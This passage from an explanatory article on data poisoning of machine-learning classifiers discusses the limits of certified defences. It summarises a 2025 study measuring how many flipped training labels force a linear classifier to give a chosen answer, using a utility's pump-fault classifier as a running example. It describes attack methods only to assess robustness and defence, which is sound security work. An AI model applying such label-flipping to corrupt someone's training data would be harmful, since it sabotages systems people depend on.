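- Training really finds the model with the lowest total loss, which is realistic for a support vector machine but not for a decision tree or a large neural network.
- The filter lets the clean records through and doesn't change with the poison. A fixed range check meets the second condition. The outlier filters that Koh and colleagues defeated don't, because the defender fits them to the poisoned table.
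- The utility has enough clean records to calculate C(θ), and future records resemble them.

Even then, the bound may not ensure that any faults are detected, because a classifier that missed every fault in the pump table would still have an error rate well below the 24% limit. The utility would need a bound far below 5%, or separate bounds for each class.

### How few labels can change one answer

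Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, measure how well a training set resists poisoning rather than defend the model. They ask how many training labels an attacker must change to get a chosen classification for one test row. The attacker can change only labels and knows only that the classifier is linear.

Their measure, r, is the smallest number of changes after which some straight boundary fits every training label and also gives the test row the chosen answer. Deciding whether r is below a given number is NP-complete, so they calculate a lower and an upper limit:

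- For the lower limit, they split the table into parts. In each part, they find the boundary that gives the chosen answer with the fewest training errors, and then add up the errors. One boundary for the whole table can't do better on any part than that part's own best boundary.
- For the upper limit, they add many copies of the test row with the chosen label, train a classifier and count how many original rows it gets wrong.

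On 15 public datasets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% of the training labels to about 32%. In one case, changing two labels out of more than a thousand was enough to produce a boundary that misclassifies a handwritten 0 as a 4. On a census table with 80,136 training rows, the average upper limit was 2,542 labels and the average lower limit was 87. The lower limit averaged less than one label on 11 of the 15 datasets, so it provides no guarantee for most test rows in those datasets.

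The definition also assumes that the classifier fits every training label, which is rarely possible with a straight boundary. If every straight boundary gets at least 5% of the rows wrong, r is at least 5% of the table for every test row, including rows that the ordinary classifier already gets wrong without an attack. A high r can therefore mean that the data is messy. Even a high lower limit doesn't protect a classifier that tolerates some training errors.

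The upper limit has the opposite problem because several boundaries may fit the changed labels, and training can produce one that doesn't give the attacker's answer. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels that the upper limit is based on and retrained, the model gave the test row the attacker's answer 93% of the time on a table of loans but only 17% on the handwritten digits.

For a utility, the list of labels may be more useful than the count. Gupta and colleagues suggest that someone who disputes a prediction could check the few labels that might have caused it. If the pump classifier passed a row shortly before a breakdown, an engineer could look up those labels in the maintenance log, starting with those from the same log entry.
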